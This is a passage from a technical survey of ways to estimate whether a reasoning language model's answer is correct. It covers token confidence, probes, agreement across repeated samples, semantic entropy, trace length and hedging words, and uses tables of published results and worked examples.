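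The online version saves tokens by stopping a trace as soon as a window's confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete traces. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary vote, which always uses 512 traces, and used 84.7% fewer tokens. Some of that reduction comes from agreement between answers rather than token confidence, because the online version also stops sampling once almost all the answers agree.

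Mallappa (2026) argues in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* that DeepConf's lowest-window score mostly measures trace length. Mallappa sampled 16 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for each of 500 mathematics problems and compared correct and incorrect traces for the same problem.

| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
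| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

A minimum tends to fall as the number of values grows. The lower of two dice averages about 2.5, and the lowest of ten averages about 1.2. Token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point, even when confidence is averaged over 2,048 tokens. That averaging would nearly eliminate the effect if confidence varied independently from one token to the next. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens within each trace, which removes the drift, most of the effect disappeared.

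The remaining signal was small. Incorrect traces had slightly more rapid fluctuation in token confidence, which is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that entropy falls more often in correct ones. Over thousands of tokens, entropy can't fall often without also rising often, so frequent falls mean frequent fluctuation. The smoothed curves in *ERR+* are better evidence of a steeper overall decline than of a difference from one token to the next.

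Mallappa's model was much smaller than those in the DeepConf tests and the problems were easier, so the results don't refute DeepConf's gains on hard competition problems. But Althoubi also found no benefit from confidence-weighted voting. None of the 280 combinations of eight models, five benchmarks and seven methods reliably beat an ordinary majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when it differed, it was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi used 8 samples per question, compared with 512 in the DeepConf tests. Keeping the top tenth of 8 traces would leave one trace and no vote, so DeepConf may need far more samples than most callers would pay for.

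Token confidence can also help locate a point to end a trace early. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which presents a method for this, reports that token confidence spikes where the final answer first appears in the trace. The spike doesn't show that the answer is right.

DeepConf and Mallappa's tests compare traces for the same question. A caller deciding which answers to send to a person has to compare answers to different questions, and a score that picks the best of 16 attempts at one problem may not rank those answers well.

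### Probes

Probes, such as the two that Kumaran fitted to Gemma 4's activations, are small classifiers. A linear probe can turn its weighted sum of activations into a probability that the answer is right. With activations h, learned weights w and a constant b, the formula is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

With just two activations of 0.8 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5, z is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Real probes use thousands of activations. To find the weights, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations, and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit, without changing the language model itself.

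Activations hold more information than next-token probabilities, so a probe trained on them might detect errors that the probabilities don't reveal. The probe might also learn a shortcut, such as flagging answers to legal questions because the model tended to get those wrong in the training set. Testing it on new sets of questions helps expose such shortcuts.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such comparison and presented it at the computational linguistics conference EACL as *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* It covers 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion weights, including Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. They trained the estimators on ten sets of questions and tested them on six others, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The reported results are averages over the models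 and test sets.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | Activations, one section of the trace at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| TLCC | Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| SFHS | Activations from all sections in order | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| GNN-SB (GraphSAGE version) | Activations, with sections linked in a graph | 0.659 | 0.154 |
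| ETTIN | Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Text of the trace, divided into sections | 0.670 | 0.148 |

ETTIN had the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA the best ECE, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues present as a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. These two methods are weak evidence for a trade-off, however, because ETTIN-HGA's AUROC is only 0.002 below ETTIN's, while each method's average varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between models. For most purposes, ETTIN-HGA is as good as the best method on both measures.

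More surprisingly, neither winner uses the activations. Both are separate language models trained to predict from a trace's text whether its answer is right. Text may be easier to learn from than activations summarized section by section, and more elaborate ways of combining the activations didn't reliably help. The limit of 4,096 tokens per trace may also have favored text, because a trace cut off in the middle is easy to recognize and unlikely to have a correct answer.

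The trained methods had an advantage over stated confidence because they learned from 10,000 questions with graded answers, while stated confidence was used without adjustment. This matters most for the ECE, which rescaling could have improved. Even the best AUROC, 0.672, means that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one about a third of the time. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, almost every method's confidence was nearly unrelated to accuracy. The benchmark includes no general-purpose models, so it can't show whether probes work better on one type of model. It also leaves out agreement because of the computation required, so it can't show whether repeated sampling would have outperformed the other methods.

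### What needs open weights

The signals in this section differ in how much access they require.

| Signal | What the caller needs | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Log-probabilities for the answer | For some models, mainly with reasoning off |
| Entropy or DeepConf score | The most probable tokens and their log-probabilities throughout the trace | Not where the developer hides the trace |
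| Interrupting a trace to read an answer | Control over generation | Not where the developer hides the trace |
| Text classifier such as ETTIN | Full text of the trace | Not from a summary |
| Probe | Activations | No |

Users can sometimes get an open-weight model's token probabilities without running the model themselves. Sharma and Chopra, for example, obtained Qwen3's from a hosting company's API. Hosting companies rarely return activations, so anyone who wants to use a probe will usually have to run the model. A developer could instead train a model to include in its output the information a probe would extract from its activations, which would make that information available to any caller.

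## Agreement between repeated answers

A caller who can't see a model's token probabilities, activations or reasoning trace can still send the same question several times and compare the answers. Agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. It estimates how often the model would give that answer across all the traces it might write, so it can show uncertainty that the final token's probability doesn't reflect.

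### Counting answers and grouping them by meaning

Suppose a model answers a question five times. Its answers are A, A, A, B and A, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. Four of the five answers are A, so

agreement = 4/5 = 0.80

The caller can also average the stated confidence over the four samples that chose A:

mean confidence for A = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.825

The 0.6 doesn't count here because it is the model's confidence in B. The average of the two scores is (0.80 + 0.825) / 2 = 0.8125.

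Five samples give only a rough estimate. A model that answers A 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of giving A five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), in which case the caller sees an agreement of 1.

Matching answers are easy to count when they are letters or numbers, but open answers are harder because the same answer can be worded differently. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had to name the city where a company is headquartered. Three of its four answers were versions of "New York" and one was "Washington, D.C." A program that looked for identical sentences could find four different answers and report an agreement of only 0.25.

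Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. In its simplest form, it uses the same formula as token entropy, but p is the share of samples in each group. For the company question, the groups have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits. It would be zero if every answer meant the same thing. The A, A, A, B, A example comes to 0.72 bits.

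Semantic entropy, unlike agreement, depends on how the minority answers are distributed. Three A's and two B's have an agreement of 0.6, and so do three A's, a B and a C. The entropy is 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.37 bits in the second, because the model gave three different answers instead of two.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested agreement, stated confidence and the average of the two on three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, science and technical subjects, and the humanities. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers repeatedly drew a few of the ten answers at random to measure how well each method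 works with fewer answers. The AUROCs below are averaged over the three models.

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and technical (8 tasks) | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities (6 tasks) | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
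| Law (one of the 6) | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

In mathematics, the combined score from two samples did better than either signal alone did with eight samples. The same was true of the averages for the other two groups of subjects. Each sample from a reasoning model includes a long trace, so using two samples instead of eight saves the caller a lot of money.

Combining agreement with stated confidence works because the two signals make up for each other's weaknesses. With two samples, agreement has only two possible values, 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. A mismatch is informative because at most one of the answers can be right, so one picked at random is right at most half the time. But most pairs match and therefore have the same score, and stated confidence breaks these ties.

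If two samples match and have a mean confidence of 0.70, their combined score is (1 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.85. If two samples disagree and the one the caller picks has a confidence of 0.95, the score is (0.5 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.725. A mismatched pair can only outrank a matching one if its confidence is more than 0.5 higher, which is unusual because models seldom state low confidence. The combined score therefore ranks nearly all matching pairs above mismatched ones and uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group.

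Del and colleagues varied the weight given to agreement when combining it with stated confidence, and found nearly the same AUROC for almost any mixture. Combining the two signals helped most where they were least correlated, which was in mathematics and with few samples. As the number of samples grew, the two signals ranked the questions more similarly, and combining them added less.

A second sample improves the score but does not make the answer more accurate. On AIME competition problems, average accuracy was 81.3% with one sample and 81.2% with two, because when two answers differ, the caller can only pick one at random. With five samples, a majority can outvote a wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 86.0%.

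The mathematics average is less reliable than it looks because one of its three tasks has only 60 problems, all from AIME. gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right, so the AUROC for that task depends on two or three mistakes. Without AIME, the average for agreement over two samples drops from 0.706 to 0.647. The combined score over two samples drops to 0.816, barely above the 0.812 for stated confidence over eight. That is still a good result for a quarter of the samples, but much of the combined score's clear lead in the table comes from AIME.

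Law is a different kind of exception because stated confidence from one sample was only slightly better than guessing, at 0.574. Seven more samples raised it by just 0.02, since averaging removes only the noise in the ratings. Agreement was the better signal in law at every number of samples, and with eight samples it also beat the combined score from two samples. Del and colleagues' statement that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence within the range they tested is right for the three subject averages but wrong for law and AIME. With eight samples, agreement was also slightly ahead in physics and engineering.

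### Agreement under long reasoning

Del and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort, using the same total number of tokens, on questions in mathematics, physics and psychology. Agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort than at low effort, while stated confidence remained a strong one. Both settings use the same weights, but low effort still involves some reasoning, so the comparison only approximates one between a reasoning model and a general-purpose model.

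Part of the reason is the number of samples. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, a model that writes 1,000 tokens per answer can answer 20 times, and one that writes 10,000 can answer only twice. Agreement over two samples is a much cruder measure than agreement over 20.

The other likely reason is that a model can try several candidate answers within one long trace, compare them and discard all but one. A model that answers briefly tends to commit to the first approach it generates, so different samples give different answers. With long traces, uncertainty that would have appeared as disagreement between short answers is resolved before the final answer, so a caller who only counts final answers can't see it.

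This can do harm when the comparison picks a wrong candidate. Suppose that a model, answering briefly, gets one question right 90% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. On a second question, it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Two samples match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on the first question and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on the second, so a mismatch is a useful warning. Now suppose that long reasoning raises the most common answer's share to 99% on the first question and 95% on the second. Two samples then match with probabilities of 0.98 and just over 0.90, so agreement hardly distinguishes the question the model gets wrong from the one it gets right.

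Stated confidence can be more reliable in this situation because the discarded candidates are still in the trace when the model rates its answer. In Yoon and colleagues' example of the Athenian reformer, the model's confidence fell when Pericles came up as a possibility, even though its answer stayed the same.

Wang, Su and colleagues report more favorable results for agreement in reasoning models, provided it is measured by counting answers rather than from token probabilities. They sampled five answers per question, besides the one being tested, and compared several measures of how much the answers varied. One was a version of semantic entropy that needs the model's token probabilities. Another was SINdex, which uses the share of samples in each group of similar answers. SINdex lowers a group's share if its answers are not very similar, so five answers that only roughly match don't count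 as complete agreement. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from the same family.

| Test | Semantic entropy, Qwen2.5 | Semantic entropy, R1-Distill | SINdex, Qwen2.5 | SINdex, R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| NQ-Open | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
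| SQuAD | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

On three of the four tests, SINdex worked about equally well for both models, while semantic entropy worked much worse for the reasoning model. The two methods also group answers differently, so the table doesn't prove that token probabilities caused the difference. But a score based only on the entropy of the answer's tokens also did worse for the reasoning model, with results of 0.46 to 0.63 for R1-Distill compared with 0.66 to 0.81 for Qwen2.5. This fits the earlier finding that token probabilities carry little information once a trace has determined the answer.

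These results don't conflict with the test on gpt-oss-20b, because Wang, Su and colleagues gave both models the same number of samples, not the same number of tokens. They also limited each output to 2,048 tokens and left out reasoning models' main answers when the trace hadn't finished within that limit. Traces that short leave less room for exploring alternatives than those in Del and colleagues' tests, which could run to 60,000 tokens.

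### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement can't expose an error that a model makes every time. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by putting 150 multiple-choice psychiatry questions to three general-purpose models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) ten times each.

| Model | Accuracy, first attempt | Same answer all ten times, questions it got right | Same answer all ten times, questions it got wrong |
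|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.0% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 82% | 26% |

For GPT-4, these percentages work out to about 113 right answers and 6 wrong ones with complete agreement. Those answers were right 95% of the time, compared with about 41% for the rest. Agreement is therefore a very useful filter, but it misses a quarter of GPT-4's mistakes, and repeating the question more times would probably not catch many of them. GPT-3.5 seldom gave the same answer all ten times, but when it did, the answer was always right.

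The samples weren't independent, because each prompt after the first listed the model's previous answers. Hanss and colleagues did this to encourage varied answers, so independent samples might agree even more often, on wrong answers as well as right ones.

In the same study, agreement correlated with accuracy in all three models (0.34, 0.68 and 0.59, in the order of the table). Stated confidence didn't correlate with accuracy in GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the correlation was weakly negative in GPT-3.5. However, Hanss and colleagues asked for the confidence before the model answered, so it was a forecast of whether the model could answer, not a rating of its answer. The results are therefore weak evidence that agreement is the better signal for general-purpose models and stated confidence for reasoning models, as in most of Del and colleagues' tasks.

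Newer reasoning models also repeat their mistakes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions about what people notice in a picture without thinking. In one example, a photograph shows a long row of law journals with gaps between them, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. The models come from three developers, so comparing answers across these companies' models wouldn't have revealed the error. Elorian chose the example to illustrate the benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

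Repeated answers can agree even when the reasoning behind them differs. In the company example from Wang, Su and colleagues, three traces ended in New York but reached it through different companies. In one, the model chose Smith Barney. In another, it named Procter & Gamble and then "Smith & Nance", and in a third it linked the founder to the advertising agency Ogilvy. New York was wrong, and the disagreement between the traces was a better sign of the error than the 75% agreement between the answers.

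Their method, RACE, turns this observation into a score. A small model first reduces each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four measures, each of which is higher when an error is more likely:

- how much the steps behind the main answer contradict the reasoning in the other samples
- how far the sampled answers disagree, measured with SINdex
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
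- what share of the names and other entities in the full trace disappear when the trace is reduced to its essential steps, as a sign of speculation

RACE had a higher AUROC than SINdex alone in 27 of 28 combinations of reasoning model and test, and its average over all 28 was 0.036 higher. On HotpotQA with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reducing the traces before comparing them raised the AUROC of the comparison from 0.66 to 0.80, as good as the full RACE method. Full traces contain so many detours that two sound arguments for the same answer can look contradictory.

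The method needs the full text of each trace, and it still relies on disagreement between traces to detect errors. If every trace recalls the same false fact, both the reasoning and the answers will match.

### Changing the question

A caller can make repeated answers more informative by changing the form of the question between attempts. If a model picks option C five times because of where C appears in the list, repeating the same prompt will give the same answer, but shuffling the options might change it.

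Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested the effect of such changes on four sets of medical exam questions. They compared each of three reasoning models with the general-purpose model it was built from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. They also tested OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, without general-purpose counterparts. The researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and shuffled the options, reworded the question so that the model had to identify true or false statements, or removed the correct option so that the right answer was "None of the above". They repeated each test with less helpful context, for example by hiding the other options.

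Reasoning usually made the models more consistent, but it didn't help the small model when the options were shuffled, and in the other two tests it reduced consistency when the context was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought reinforces itself, so an early mistake caused by missing context becomes more entrenched as the model writes. They don't test this explanation, though a similar pattern appears in the traces where gpt-oss-20b reasoned its way to a wrong year.

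All the models did badly when the correct option was missing, and the general-purpose models did worst. Most picked a wrong option even when "None of the above" was listed. When only the instructions mentioned that the correct option might be missing, most models gave a consistent answer less than 40% of the time.

Each answer in the study was already the majority choice from five samples, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of the changes in answers between formats. A model could settle on the right answer in one format and a wrong one in another, and a caller who saw only the second format might find strong agreement on the wrong answer. The true failure rates may be higher than the study found, because the researchers used only questions that several models could already answer.

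*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, combines repeated attempts with altered questions. It tests 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that keep the same logic but change the wording, objects or layout. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the strict rule gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

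The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but passed an average of 85.8% of families under the strict rule. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. Every model solved more families at least once than every time, and the difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

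Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would pass about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed many more than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. By the same figures, sets of 16 attempts with any errors had between four and five on average. A caller who repeated a question from one of these sets would therefore have a fair chance of seeing the answers disagree, unless the errors all fell on one variant.

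Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If a model misreads an image, a longer trace extends its reasoning from that mistake, so raising the effort setting is a poor remedy for inconsistent answers about images.

The benchmark exaggerates how often current models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal gives the human raters' average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, lower than the best models'.

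Consistency also separates the leading models on harder material. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has models answer 161 questions about scientific images three times each. Many models solved a similar number of questions at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon came first by answering 103 questions correctly on all three attempts, two more than GPT-6 Astra. A caller choosing between models with similar single-attempt scores might prefer the more consistent one, but its rarer mistakes could be harder to detect by repeating the question.

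Most people ask a chatbot a question only once, so they never see how its answer varies. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff checked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The charity's report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes mostly reliable answers and only a few clear failures of consistency, including one case where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

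The charity found other recurring problems that repeating a question may not reveal. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that gave the same out-of-date benefit rate every day for ten weeks would have an agreement of 1. Full Fact could identify such errors only because its fact checkers had written benchmark answers to compare with the chatbots'.

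## Length and wording of the reasoning

Repeating a question multiplies the cost of answering it. Measuring the length of a single reasoning trace costs nothing extra, because the caller already pays for the tokens and doesn't have to query the model again. If a model reasons for longer when it has difficulty with a question, a long trace is a warning that the answer may be wrong. A slow reply or a trace full of words such as "wait" and "maybe" might be a warning too.

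### Trace length and stated confidence

Devic and colleagues tested trace length on their four reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-32B, using ten sets of questions and three prompts that asked for stated confidence. Most sets were multiple-choice exams, but TriviaQA and NonambigQA had open-ended factual questions. They treated a shorter trace as a more confident one. In every model, the average AUROC for length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the average for stated confidence. Length worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

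For OpenThinker2, one of the four reasoning models, the AUROC for length ranged from 0.616 on SuperGPQA to 0.810 on TriviaQA. Length was a much weaker signal in the general-purpose models that these reasoning models came from. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, its average AUROC was 0.558, and on NonambigQA it was 0.434, meaning that longer answers were slightly more likely to be right.

Adding the two signals together worked better than using either one. Confidence and length have different units, so the researchers first standardized each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (SD). Length gets a minus sign because a short trace is the good sign:

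score = (confidence − mean confidence) / SD of confidence − (length − mean length) / SD of length

Here are five invented answers, with a mean confidence of 85% (SD 11 points) and a mean length of 4,400 tokens (SD 2,330).

| Answer | Stated confidence | Trace length | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2,000 | 0.91 + 1.03 = 1.94 | Right |
| 2 | 95% | 6,000 | 0.91 − 0.69 = 0.23 | Right |
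| 3 | 85% | 2,000 | 0 + 1.03 = 1.03 | Right |
| 4 | 85% | 8,000 | 0 − 1.54 = −1.54 | Wrong |
| 5 | 65% | 4,000 | −1.83 + 0.17 = −1.65 | Wrong |

Stated confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.92, because answers 3 and 4 tie. Length alone scores 0.83, because answer 2 is right but has a longer trace than answer 5. The sum ranks all three right answers above both wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1.

In the real tests, the sum was the best of the three methods in 110 of 120 combinations of model, question set and prompt. One reason is probably that trace length breaks ties between answers with the same confidence score. Skywork-OR1 gave its confidence only in multiples of 5, mostly values such as 85 and 95, whereas two traces almost never have exactly the same length. The method needs a batch of earlier answers to calculate the means and standard deviations, but those answers don't have to be graded.

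Length seems to stop predicting accuracy on questions far beyond the model's ability. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which then returned their full traces. On Omni-MATH, where the models solved about 70% of the mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 6.2% in DeepSeek-R1 and 3% in Claude for every extra 1,000 words of reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they got about 9% right, there was no visible relationship between length and accuracy. The two tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, but Devic and colleagues also found that length and stated confidence were weaker signals on subsets where accuracy was poor.

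### Why wrong answers have longer traces

Hard questions need more steps and also produce more mistakes, but this does not seem to fully explain why trace length predicts errors. Devic and colleagues tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had helped rate for difficulty. Traces that ended in right answers got longer as the problems got harder. But among problems with the same rating, including the hardest ones, length still predicted correctness better than chance.

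GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to what OpenThinker2 finds hard. Comparing attempts at the same question is a stricter test because it holds the question's difficulty constant. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, with 100 samples per question. In reasoning models, the wrong attempts were longer on average than the right ones, and on mathematics problems this was clearest at the highest difficulty level. Difficulty therefore can't fully explain why wrong attempts are longer. Length is still useful as a sign of difficulty, since a caller deciding which answers to send to a person wants to catch the hard questions.

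A second possible cause is the training algorithm. The original version of GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length. In the earlier example with two successes in eight attempts, a failure had an advantage of −0.58, which is −0.00058 per token for a 1,000-token response but only −0.000145 per token for a 4,000-token one. Training therefore penalizes each token of a wrong answer less if the answer is long, and rewards each token of a right answer more if the answer is short.

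A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version and averaged the AUROCs over the ten question sets.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Trace length | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.558 | 0.618 |
| After GRPO | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| After Dr. GRPO | 0.591 | 0.569 |

Length improved at least as much without the division, so the bias isn't necessary for the signal to appear. But both gains are small, and much of the stronger signal in the 32-billion-weight models may be inherited from DeepSeek-R1. All four of those models learned from its traces, directly or through R1-Distill, and other researchers had already noticed that DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces when it is wrong.

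Devic and colleagues favor a third explanation, based on what they call forking tokens. These are words, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", that tend to appear where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread, so the text could easily have gone another way. Counting the 50 highest-entropy tokens in OpenThinker2's traces gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting only the best single word for each set gave 0.724, though this is a little inflated because the researchers picked the word after seeing the results. The best word was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets.

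It is hard to tell whether these words matter in themselves, because a longer text contains more of almost every word. The median correlation between the word counts and length was well over 0.8. The researchers report that words with higher average entropy make better signals, which is some evidence that the kind of word matters. Althoubi found the opposite in a direct test on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. Counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after Althoubi removed the part of the counts that length could predict.

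An error can make reasoning longer. In an example from *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a small slip while checking the result, and then gets stuck on the contradiction, repeatedly writing "Wait". The paper's method detects this kind of burst by tracking the ratio of the average entropy of recent tokens to the average so far, and ends the reasoning when the ratio gets too high.

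### Answer length in general-purpose models

Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. Althoubi disagrees, reporting that on MATH-500 length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning models and 0.878 in four general-purpose ones. Two of the pairs compared a Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off. The highest AUROC came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training.

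Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the questions. Across all eight models, the AUROC for length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on open mathematics problems and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice tests. Lucky guesses account for some of this difference. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA Diamond right, where guessing alone would get 25%. If it could solve 18% of the questions and guessed the rest, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. No signal from the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so in this case even a signal that perfectly separated solved questions from guesses would have an AUROC of only about 0.735.

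Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA has open questions and was the set on which length worked best for OpenThinker2. It probably matters more whether the task makes a general-purpose model write out its working. The model does this on competition problems, so its answers get longer as the problems get harder. On a trivia question, it may write one or two sentences however uncertain it is, while a reasoning model can go back and forth between several candidate answers.

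Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no stable link between length and correctness in general-purpose models, even in mathematics. But they compared attempts at the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty, while Althoubi's AUROC includes it. The two results are consistent if a general-purpose model's answer length reflects how hard the problem is but not whether a particular attempt is correct. Length is then enough for choosing which mathematics answers to check, but little help in choosing the best of several attempts at one problem.

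Length is also a risky signal to use on new material. In all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC was lower on the other four tests than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. In six of the eight, its AUROC fell more than that of any other signal.

### Words of doubt

Reasoning models express doubt far more often than general-purpose models do. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label nine kinds of behavior in 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, on three text benchmarks and three with images. Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, and general-purpose models in 4% to 28%. For each behavior, the researchers calculated the "lift":

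lift = accuracy when the behavior is present − accuracy when it is absent

The lift for acknowledging uncertainty was −13.9 percentage points on text and −16.1 on images. Reasoning training also greatly increased hypothesis testing, which had a lift of only +1.0, and self-correction, which had a lift of +12.4 on text and +20.1 on images. But it barely changed the behaviors with the highest lifts. The researchers call this mismatch the Amplification-Lift Gap.

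A lift of −14 points is a weak signal. Suppose 50 of 100 traces contain doubt, and the answer is right in 29 of those 50 (58%) and in 36 of the other 50 (72%). Pairing each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones gives 2,275 pairs. In 36 × 21 = 756 of them, only the wrong answer's trace contains doubt. Another 1,113 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (756 + 556.5) / 2,275, or about 0.58.

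What the study calls confidence calibration, meaning that the certainty of the wording fits the strength of the reasoning, has one of the highest lifts. On text, traces with this quality were right 99.6% of the time, and traces without it were right 20.0% of the time. A caller shouldn't expect a gap close to this large in practice, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the traces. It could mark a confident trace as overconfident simply because the answer was wrong.

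Nyandwi and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They used eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems, generated by a reasoning and a general-purpose version of Qwen3-4B. In the reasoning version, traces with doubt were right about as often as traces without it (+0.6 points). In the general-purpose version, they were right 9.4 points less often. Doubt in a reasoning model's trace therefore seems to show that the question is hard, not that the attempt is failing. Traces with self-correction were right more often, by 26.7 points in the reasoning version. A "wait" that leads to a correction is a good sign, but a program that only counts words can't distinguish it from a "wait" that doesn't.

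Wang, Zhu and colleagues did find a difference between attempts at the same question. In two R1-Distill models, wrong attempts had more hedges and more words like "wait" and "alternatively" relative to their length. They measured how often the words occurred, while Nyandwi and colleagues recorded only whether doubt was present. This may explain the disagreement, because the presence of doubt can barely vary when nearly every trace contains a "maybe".

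They also trained a simple classifier on these word frequencies. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. These scores are less impressive than they look, because if a model is right 76% of the time, a classifier that labels every answer as right has an F1 score of 2 × 0.76 / 1.76 = 0.86.

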